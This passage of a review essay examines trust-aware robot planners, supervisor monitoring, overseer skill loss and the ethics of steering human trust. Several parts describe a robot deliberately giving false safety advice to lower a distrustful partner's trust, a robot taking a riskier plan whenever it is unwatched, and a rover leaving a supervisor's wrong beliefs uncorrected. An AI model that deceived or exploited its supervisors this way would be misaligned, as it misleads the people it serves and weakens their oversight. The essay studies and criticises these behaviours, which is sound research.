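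The rules are crude. A supervisor who let the drone finish and saw it arrive safely by a strange route might trust it more, but in the version the researchers tested, her trust always falls.

If the drone can send messages, it may not need to build trust. Explaining the route takes 7 minutes per job, which is less than the surprising plan takes even when the supervisor's trust is highest, and after the first explanation she knows about the scaffolding. Acting without explanation is better only when explanations are time-consuming or do not work.

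The framework assumes that a full explanation raises trust as surely as an expected plan does, but the researchers ask whether people respond to the two in the same way. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between a language model's plans with and without explanations. However, the explanations may have revealed the planner's limitations, in which case higher trust would have been a mistake.

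### A rover with more room than the astronaut thinks

In the demonstration, an astronaut on Mars supervises a rover. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples together, but she believes it must empty its store before collecting another. In the first job, with two metal samples, the plan she expects has seven actions. The optimal plan leaves out the unnecessary emptying and has six.

The planner chose the expected plan at the three lower levels of trust and the lowest-cost plan at the highest. This trust-aware policy had a value of −179.34 when starting from the lowest level, compared with −415.89 for always choosing the expected plan. These values are negative discounted total costs, so its cost was 57% lower.

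The comparison was calculated within the model, so it holds only if trust and watching follow the model's rules. In the plans the researchers write out for the first job, the rover never tells the astronaut that its store has room for more, although one message could correct her model of the rover for every later job.

### Seventy-nine supervisors

The researchers then recruited 79 people, nearly all engineering or computer science students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. The robot moved around a grid to do tasks such as bringing coffee to a room. Participants saw a map that differed from the robot's and read that the robot should take the shortest path but might understand the map differently.

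In each round, participants could watch the robot or label images for 100 extra points. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. If they watched and stopped the robot because it was doing something wrong, they received 50. After each round, they answered Muir's four trust questions, and their score determined the robot's next task.

The trust-aware robot did what people expected at the two lower levels of trust and used its most efficient plan at the two higher ones. This policy came up most often when the researchers varied the model's assumptions. The other robots always acted as expected, always used the most efficient plan, or chose between the two at random.

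The researchers excluded everyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, because these people had seen too little of the robot's behaviour. The reported test statistics imply that 52 people remained. The table gives the change in trust in standard deviations.

| Robot | Recruited | Analysed | Trust after last round (0 to 1) | Change since first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | +0.84 |
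| Always as expected | 18 | 10 | – | +1.59 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 | −0.05 |
| Always cheapest plan | 17 | 13 | 0.385 | −0.05 |

Final trust was significantly higher with the trust-aware robot than with the random one or the one that always used its lowest-cost plan. A stricter test compared how much trust grew between the first and last rounds. Here the trust-aware robot differed significantly from the random robot (p = .039), but it differed significantly from the lowest-cost robot only when the researchers removed a possible outlier (p = .096 with the outlier included). One reason may be that people first rated their trust after the robot had completed a job, so some of the difference could have arisen before the first rating.

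The exclusions are a bigger problem. How often people watched depended partly on how the robot behaved, so excluding those who rarely watched may have changed the groups in different ways. It removed about a quarter of the trust-aware group and almost half of the group whose robot always acted as expected. The planner is also supposed to save the most for people who rarely watch.

The researchers found no significant difference in trust growth between the trust-aware robot and the one that always acted as expected, and they suggest that both build trust about equally well. With 28 people, the test could easily have missed a difference. Measured in standard deviations, trust rose almost twice as much for the robot that always acted as expected as for the trust-aware robot.

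### One very expensive task

The trust-aware robot's cost averaged 156, compared with 3,170 for the robot that always acted as expected. This measure combined the cost of the robot's actions with the minutes people spent watching. Almost all of the gap comes from one task.

| Task | Trust level | Cost of expected plan | Cost of cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | Lowest | 8 | 6 |
| Bring coffee to a room | Second | 12 | 6 |
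| Bring coffee to a room, on another map | Third | 17 | 8 |
| Move coffee between rooms | Highest | 500 | 19 |

The robot that always acted as expected earned people's trust but then had to do the last task at a cost of 500 in each round. A robot that acted as expected in the first three tasks and took the lower-cost route only in the fourth would have cost at most 9 more per round than the trust-aware one. It would only need to compare the two plans' costs, without estimating anyone's trust. The detour in that task was not very strange, since it was a valid route on the participants' map, with 19 steps instead of 13.

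The printed standard deviation of cost for the robot that always acted as expected, 4,044.63, is also wrong. The total cost of ten rounds could be at most about 5,030, including 30 minutes of watching, and ten totals in that range with an average of 3,170 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2,560. The printed standard deviations also give a t statistic (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error) of about 3.2, not the reported 9.63.

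A standard deviation of about 1,350, a third of the printed one, would be possible and would produce the reported 9.63. The same printed figures appear in the published conference version of *Trust-Aware Planning* and in Zahedi's (2023) dissertation, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*. The difference in average cost would be significant with either standard deviation.

### How much trust affects watching

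The planner assumes that trust alone determines how often people watch. The researchers used data from the three groups without the trust-aware robot to estimate how often people actually watched.

| Trust level | Assumed in the rover demonstration | Estimated from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 72% |
| Second | 74% | 64% |
| Third | 49% | 52% |
| Highest | 24% | 23% |

People watched less as their trust rose, and the estimated rates led to the same policy as before. But trust was only weakly related to individual decisions to watch. In a related analysis of 62 people from the same larger experiment, Zahedi found a correlation of −0.21 between trust and the decision to watch, so trust accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

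The points probably also affected whether participants watched. A participant who labelled images earned 200 points if the robot succeeded and lost 100 overall if it failed. One who watched earned 100 if it succeeded and 50 if she had to stop it. Labelling was therefore the better choice if she thought the robot had more than a 60% chance of success. If the labelling itself had earned only 25 points, that threshold would have been 90%. A planner that learned the rates in one workplace could badly misjudge a supervisor elsewhere who had the same trust but less urgent work.

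The researchers say the next step for their framework is a POMDP version, in which trust is hidden. Mangalindan and colleagues already estimate trust from interventions, and their estimates followed the same pattern as people's own reports. But their supervisors watched throughout. A supervisor who isn't watching won't intervene, so the lack of an intervention is weak evidence of trust when the supervisor may not have been watching.

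### How little watching is enough

*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta and Zahedi, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, looks at the problem from the supervisor's side. It treats a single job as a game between a supervisor and a robot that prefers the easier but riskier of two plans. The robot chooses the safe plan if she always watches, which wastes her time, and the risky plan if she never does. In many such games, neither side has a fixed choice that stays best once the other responds, so she should watch some of the time.

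In an example from the dissertation, a robot delivers coffee and a parcel. Carrying both on one tray saves a trip, but some supervisors consider it unsafe because the coffee might spill. The safe plan has a cost of 17.80. The risky plan has a cost of 13.54 if nobody watches and 26.54 if a supervisor who thinks it unsafe watches and stops it.

The robot therefore saves 4.26 by taking the risk unwatched and loses 8.74 if she catches it. The expected saving and loss are equal when she watches with probability 4.26 / (4.26 + 8.74), or about 33%. This is a point on what Sengupta and Zahedi call the trust boundary. If she watches less often, the robot does better by taking the risk.

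People did not find this point easily. In one experiment, 32 graduate students divided an hour between watching the robot and marking exam papers, and received feedback after each of five attempts. On the first attempt, 18 watched more than they needed to and nine watched too little. By the fourth attempt, about 45% had never come within five percentage points of the best share. In a second experiment with 26 students, half were advised to watch at least 10 of the robot's 29 steps and stayed much closer to the best strategy than the other half.

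In the game, the supervisor can watch less because the risk of being caught keeps the robot to the safe plan. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, she watches less because she trusts the robot, and the robot uses that freedom to depart from the plan she expects.

### If the robot's map is wrong

That freedom is harmless only if the robot's model of the task is correct, which the researchers assume throughout. In their experiment, both of the robot's plans would always reach the goal, so watching never prevented a failure and stopping the robot was always a mistake. Since complete trust would have been correct and low trust could only do harm, the experiment cannot show whether the planner produces calibrated trust.

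The researchers acknowledge that real robots can be wrong. They propose including a small probability that an unwatched job fails, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust when it does. If the penalty is high enough, the planner would no longer try to win complete trust. Designers could also make the robot less certain of its model.

Suppose 5% of unwatched flights fail, each failure loses the equivalent of 200 minutes, and the inspector prevents every failure when she watches. Each unwatched flight then loses 10 minutes on average. At the top level, where she leaves 76% of flights unwatched, the surprising route averages 7.68 + 7.60 = 15.28 minutes in total. The expected route totals only 10 minutes when she watches the whole flight.

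Like trust calibration cues, the remedy needs a realistic estimate of the machine's errors. It also leaves the robot with few ways to reduce excessive trust. Under the framework's rules, an expected plan always raises trust, and trust falls only when the supervisor catches the robot doing something surprising. Warning the supervisor about the robot's limits would be a better way to lower trust, but the rules would have to be changed to allow it.

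The group's later paper, *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), defines how much trust is appropriate. It bases trust on a person's belief that the machine will meet a particular requirement. She may consider several models of the machine possible, so this belief is the average probability of meeting the requirement across those models, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her trust is appropriate if this average equals the machine's actual probability of meeting the requirement.

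For example, the inspector might require the drone to find at least four of the five cracks on a span. She thinks there is a 70% chance that its camera has a fog filter. She expects the drone to succeed 90% of the time with the filter and 20% without it, so her overall estimate of its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the drone has no filter and her other estimates are right, the correct figure is 0.20, and one message about the camera would correct her trust. Because both figures are probabilities, this definition avoids comparing a questionnaire score with a success rate.

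To test the framework, Zahedi and colleagues changed what people believed about a robot and measured their trust before and after. In one scenario from the dissertation, people first learned that a robot might or might not be able to lift a heavy block, then watched a video in which it succeeded or failed. Trust changed when beliefs changed, as the framework predicts. These tests did not address whether a planner could keep trust at the appropriate level over many jobs.

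### Supervisors who lose the skill to supervise

Even a planner with a good estimate of its own errors may be wrong about the supervisor. The framework lets her resume watching whenever her trust falls and assumes that she will be as good at it as before. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," which makes this unlikely for people who oversee AI agents.

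People who delegate a task practise it less, and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to notice a mistake. Those who still check the agent face so many requests for approval that they stop reading them carefully. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over on the rare occasions when that is necessary.

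Some evidence comes from a 2025 study, reported in Communications of the ACM, of endoscopists who routinely used AI to look for precancerous lesions. The share of examinations without AI in which they found such lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year and describe AI as improving their performance while eroding their underlying expertise.

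These studies concern people's skill at their own work, not their ability to catch an AI's errors. The two are probably related, since an inspector who can no longer recognise a faint crack cannot tell that the drone has missed one. But Mitchell and colleagues also rely on programmers' reports that their own attention fades and on early findings about brain activity during essay writing. Their case would be stronger with an experiment that followed the same overseers for months and measured how many of an agent's errors they caught.

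A loss of skill in the inspector would distort the planner's calculation. If she prevents only half of the drone's failures, an expected flight that she watches throughout comes to 10 + 5 = 15 minutes, almost as much as the 15.28 minutes for a surprising flight at the top level of trust. The planner would gain little by keeping her watching, although the drone had become no safer.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more output of that kind. A planner that inferred trust from how rarely someone watches could similarly mistake exhaustion for trust.

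Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They reply to the suggestion that better explanations will solve the problem by arguing that people rarely study explanations closely, and that doing so requires the same abilities people are losing. That is a fair worry about a planner that corrects the supervisor's model with messages, though a short message about scaffolding is much easier for her to study than a long record of an agent's reasoning.

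Constant checking causes fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. A robot that lets its supervisor ignore routine jobs could help, provided she keeps her skills in other ways. They suggest working regularly without AI and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. The inspector might examine one span in ten by hand, and the software might occasionally show her a photograph with a known crack left unmarked.

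The supervisor could also check some of the drone's flights after they finish. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) discusses auditing an agent's work afterwards and steering it along the way, as well as monitoring it in real time. In Zahedi's framework, a supervisor who did not watch learns only whether the robot reached its goal. That would be enough for a coffee delivery, but not for an inspection, because a drone can miss a crack even if it completes its route.

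## What a trust-aware robot should maximise

Most trust-aware planners maximise the team's reward, and raise or lower trust only when that increases the reward. Designers could instead have a robot maximise trust, keep trust close to the robot's trustworthiness, or combine these aims.

### Two spans and four objectives

Suppose the drone has enough battery to inspect one more foggy span while the inspector watches, and it must choose between two. The drone will almost certainly find the wide cracks in one span. It will miss some of the hairline cracks in the other, but inspecting that span is worth more to the team. Trust here means the share of cracks the inspector expects the drone to find in fog, and the correct figure is 60%. The table gives invented results for an inspector who trusts the drone too much and one who trusts it too little.

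| | Wide cracks | Hairline cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Task points | 4 | 6 |
| Overtrusting inspector's trust afterwards | 82% | 62% |
| Undertrusting inspector's trust afterwards | 58% | 38% |

The drone earns the most points by inspecting the hairline cracks whoever is watching, and gains the most trust by always inspecting the wide ones. It brings trust closest to 60% by inspecting the hairline cracks in front of the first inspector and the wide cracks in front of the second. A planner that maximises a weighted sum of points and trust chooses the wide cracks if each percentage point of trust counts for more than 0.1 task points.

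Maximising trust is the hardest of these aims to defend, because it rewards the robot for any belief in its favour, whether or not it is true. Keeping trust close to the robot's trustworthiness is a better aim, but trust can be close for the wrong reason. The second inspector's trust is nearly right only because she saw an unusually easy span, and she may now expect the drone to find hairline cracks just as well.

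*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* avoids this problem by judging calibration by its results. Trust is perfectly calibrated if the person can tell when the AI is right and so earns the best possible reward. Miscalibration is measured by the reward the team loses by following wrong opinions. This makes calibration part of the task reward, but the standard is very demanding, because a person who knows that the drone finds 60 cracks in 100 still can't tell which 40 it missed.

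*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a conflict for AI advisers. Contradicting a confident person can reduce their trust even when the AI is right, while agreeing builds trust but can reinforce the person's mistakes. The paper proposes adaptively combining models in a way that takes people's behaviour into account.

The merging car built by Mun and colleagues has an explicit formula, whose result the planner tries to keep low:

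belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost is low when the other driver is unsure whether the car will yield, and the trust cost is low when she is sure that it will. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the car will yield, Mun and colleagues' formulas give an influence cost of 0.05 and a trust cost of 0.93. At 90%, they are 0.39 and 0.20. The trust cost therefore measures only how predictable and accommodating the car seems. The adaptive version switches β between 0 and 1, and the authors leave intermediate values to future work.

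### When people do the opposite

The robot's best action also depends on its model of how people behave when they distrust it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* simulates a robot that scouts 15 sites and recommends whether its human partner should wear heavy protective gear at each. Her trust follows Guo and Yang's Beta model, with a weight of 10 for each success and 20 for each failure, and the probability that she takes the robot's advice equals her trust. When she doesn't take it, she either decides for herself using less accurate intelligence reports (the "disuse" model) or does the opposite of what the robot recommends (the "reverse psychology" model).

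Combining health and time losses with the paper's weights gives these costs:

| | Threat inside | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| She wears the gear | 61 | 50 |
| She goes without | 110 | 6 |

Gear is worth wearing if the chance of a threat is above about 47%. Suppose the chance is 10%, which makes the expected loss 16.4 without gear and 51.1 with it. If her trust is 0.25 and she follows the reverse psychology model, she goes without gear only 25% of the time when the robot truthfully recommends doing so, for an expected loss of 42.4. If the robot falsely recommends wearing gear, she goes without it 75% of the time, and the expected loss falls to 25.1.

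The false advice will probably prove wrong, which lowers her trust further and makes her next reversal more likely. The worst level of trust for the team is 0.5, where she is equally likely to choose either option whatever the robot recommends. The optimal planner therefore moves trust away from 0.5, and if trust is already low, it gives bad advice to lower it further. In the disuse model, the planner has no reason to lower her trust, because low trust only makes her rely on worse information.

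To correct the manipulation, the paper adds a bonus whenever the recommendation matches what is inside the site. At site k the bonus is

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 1 at the tenth. In the example, truthful advice would earn the bonus 90% of the time and false advice 10% of the time. At the first site, truthful advice therefore earns 24 more bonus points on average, which outweighs the 17 points saved by false advice. At the last site the bonus is almost zero, so the planner again misleads anyone who distrusts it.

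The table shows average rewards over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Robot's objective | Robot assumes that people... | Reward if people do the opposite | Reward if people decide for themselves | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | do the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task reward and bonus | do the opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
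| Task reward | decide for themselves | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

The bonus lowers the result by 65 points, or about 8%, if people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, but raises it by 46 points if they decide for themselves, because the manipulation wrongly assumed they would do the opposite. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus never lowers the result by more than about 3 points.

The robot in the last row does not manipulate anyone. Compared with the manipulative robot in the first row, it scores 110 points lower with contrary people and 98 points higher with the others. If slightly more than half of distrustful people decide for themselves, truthful advice is better on average, even judged by task reward alone.

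These results come entirely from simulations, so they do not show how often people reverse a robot's advice. Some people probably do, since the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's flight simulator tended to do the opposite of what their aid advised when its confidence was low. When there are only two options, reversing the advice is also reasonable for someone who thinks it is usually wrong.

Aiming only for calibrated trust has another weakness. The manipulative robot's advice is mostly false, and its partner ends with trust of 0.22 in it, so her trust is roughly calibrated. A planner can match trust to trustworthiness by making the robot less trustworthy, unless its objective also rewards good advice.

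### Limiting the cost of seeking trust

A designer who adds a trust bonus has to decide how large to make it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, let the designer set the largest acceptable loss of task reward and then calculate a bonus that respects it. Their bonus for a change in trust is

bonus = γΦ(new trust state) − Φ(old trust state)

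where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, assigns a number to every trust state. Suppose there is no discounting, and Φ is 10 when trust is low and 30 when it is high. Gaining trust earns 20 points and losing it costs 20, so the robot cannot profit by losing trust and winning it back. Over a mission, all the bonuses cancel except for the difference between the final potential and the initial one. Guo and colleagues use this to prove a limit on how much task reward the bonus can cost.

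They tested the method in a similar simulated search, with people who do the opposite of what the robot advises when they distrust it. At the first site, the robot estimated a 6% chance of danger, so the truthful advice was to go without gear. With no bonus, it advised using gear when trust fell below about 0.5. As the permitted loss rose to 30 and then 300 points, the robot gave truthful advice at more levels of trust, and the actual loss stayed within the limit.

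The same method can reward the robot when trust moves towards a target, such as the robot's true reliability. Guo and colleagues described this version but did not simulate it.

### Whose values the reward reflects

"Task reward" doesn't specify who decides what a good result is. A soldier may care more about speed, or more about safety, than a robot's designers do. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2024) simulated people and robots that gave different weights to protecting health and saving time. The mismatch did little harm to trust when threats were rare but lowered it when they were common.

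When the robot and the simulated people were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though they shared values, because the people judged each recommendation by its immediate result, which makes caution look wasteful.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a robot that learns a person's values. Their 54 participants, all students, searched a simulated town in three missions of 40 sites each. As in the group's earlier experiment with simulated houses, software recommended at each site whether to send in an armoured robot first. Each participant worked with three versions of the software:

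- One had fixed values and assumed that the participant shared them.
- One learned the participant's values and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still pursued its own.
- One learned the participant's values and adopted them.

The learning method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's values from their choices. If a participant enters a dangerous house unprotected, the software raises its estimate of how much that person values time. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the software started with an estimate based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24, it started with no information about which weights were likely.

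| | Fixed values | Learns values | Learns and adopts values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
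| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In the first experiment, adopting people's values did not raise trust or agreement, and people intended to rely on the adaptive version of the software less than on the fixed one. The researchers suggest that even slight adaptation may have made the software less predictable. In the second experiment, adopting people's values significantly raised trust, agreement and intention to rely on the software.

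Trust in the version with fixed values, which does not learn, was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. This suggests that its values suited the first group much better. Sensible default values may therefore achieve most of what learning does, at least for people as similar to one another as these students.

Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although the score weighted health and time by each participant's stated preferences. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a real improvement. But participants in the second experiment also thought they had performed better with the adaptive version, so they may have liked its recommendations more than they benefited from them.

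### The argument against steering trust

A planner with the right values could still choose actions for their effect on a person's trust. One can argue as follows that this is wrong even when it helps the team:

1. A person who bears the risk of relying on a robot is entitled to decide how far to rely on it.
2. She can make that decision herself only if her evidence fairly reflects what the robot can do.
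3. A planner that steers trust selects her evidence according to the decision it will produce.
4. The planner therefore largely makes the decision for her, while she believes that she made it.
5. Treating someone this way is wrong even if the outcome is good.

The last premise is close to Kant's view that people must never be used merely as means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a related concern that robots whose behaviour or appearance involves deception may threaten human dignity or violate the Kantian requirement of "respect for humanity".

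Someone who judges actions by their results would reject that premise and ask whether deception does any good. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, looked for cases where it does. They modelled an automated car going straight as a human driver turns left across its path. The car can announce on an external display that it will go first, then yield. In 40 of 484 cases (8.3%), a successful deception made the encounter safer. An experiment in a virtual-reality driving simulator supported the model.

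Even taken at face value, these results are a weak case for lying. Liu and colleagues also found that the display made encounters less efficient when people had little trust in it. If drivers learned that such displays are sometimes false, they would have reason to doubt the true ones too, so deceiving people in 8% of cases could do harm in the other 92%.

The third premise is too broad, because choosing evidence for its effect on someone's beliefs can also make those beliefs more accurate. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied people who infer a robot's objective by assuming that the robot acts rationally. A robot that plans around this assumption can exploit it, but in their simulations and user study, planning this way could also lead the robot to communicate more through its actions. For example, the drone might turn towards a span earlier than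 necessary so that the inspector can see where it is going.

Designers have three ways to answer the argument without giving up trust-aware planning, and the first is to disclose the plan. The table-clearing robot could announce that it starts with the bottles so that its partner can see how it handles easy objects, and the plan should still work. If a plan would fail once people knew about it, it probably depends on misleading them. But disclosure does not remove every objection, because a driver who knows that a merging car is deliberately unpredictable still can't predict its next move, so the car can still pressure her to yield.

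A second answer is for the inspector to consent in advance to the drone choosing its route partly by its estimate of her trust. However, the drivers around an automated car have not consented, and an employee may not feel free to refuse. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) stresses how difficult informed consent is with social robots. It would be especially difficult with trust-aware planning, because the person would have to understand what the software infers about her and how that changes its behaviour.

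The third answer is to restrict the robot to true information. This would rule out the false advice about protective gear and the warehouse robot's denials of its mistakes, but the robot could still influence people. Mun and colleagues cite theoretical work by Peng and colleagues on the minimum trust a robot needs to influence people transparently.

True information can also mislead. If the drone found 12 of 20 cracks in a test, a display that showed only those 12 would contain nothing false, but the inspector would expect too much of the drone. A better rule is that a message must be true and omit nothing that would change her mind. The same rule could apply to demonstrations. The drone could inspect the span with wide cracks first if its display also showed that it often misses hairline cracks.

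With that rule, the argument is much weaker against planners that only choose a sensible order of work. It is still strong against deliberate failures, because a robot that drops a bottle it could have held gives its partner false evidence about its ability.

### Dividing the work instead

A robot can also take over the tasks it does better than the person, without trying to change the person's trust. To do this, it needs an estimate of what the person can do, which researchers call artificial trust. Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020), in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed tracking both the person's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the person as they work, so that the robot can act on both estimates.

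Suppose a foggy span and a clear one each have 20 cracks, and the inspector has time to examine only one by hand. She finds 75% of cracks, while the drone finds 60% in fog and 90% in clear weather. If she takes the foggy span, the team should find 15 + 18 = 33 cracks. If she takes the clear one, it should find 15 + 12 = 27. The better division depends on their skills, so the software can recommend it without first changing how much she trusts the drone.

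Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, divide artificial trust into beliefs about a person's competence and willingness. They suggest inferring competence from performance and tool use. Evidence about willingness could include how often someone abandons tasks or breaks commitments, and whether the effort seems worthwhile to that person. If wet steelwork cuts the inspector's chance of finishing the foggy span to 50%, the expected total for the first division drops to 7.5 + 18 = 25.5, and she should take the clear span instead.

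A worker might reasonably object to a robot that records such things. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* that the estimates may also be wrong, and that the software has no correct value to check them against. They warn that telling people about a low estimate could damage their relationship with the machine. They also note that someone must still choose an objective, since the division of work that people like best may not be the safest or the most productive.

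Evidence that this approach works is limited. The 2024 paper proposes an experiment in which a software agent takes the rescue tasks its partner likes least, but reports no results. Webb and Hunt propose that each robot keep separate models of its trust in its teammates and their trust in it, because each model requires different evidence. They have not tested this in a team either.

*Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) comes closer to a test. It compared four models of trust with a baseline that ignored trust when assigning tasks in teams of several people and robots. Including trust improved performance in the larger teams, but no single model was best. Three of the four models came from earlier work, including Xu and Dudek's and Guo and Yang's, which estimate people's trust in robots. The result is therefore little evidence on whether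 it helps to estimate what people can do.

Reassigning work can also create the same trap as undertrust, because software that stops giving a trainee foggy spans never records the trainee getting better at them. Occasionally assigning each partner a task that the other currently does better would provide new evidence, though the team would miss a few cracks as a result. The choice of tasks also affects the inspector's trust, because a drone that gets only easy spans will build an impressive record.
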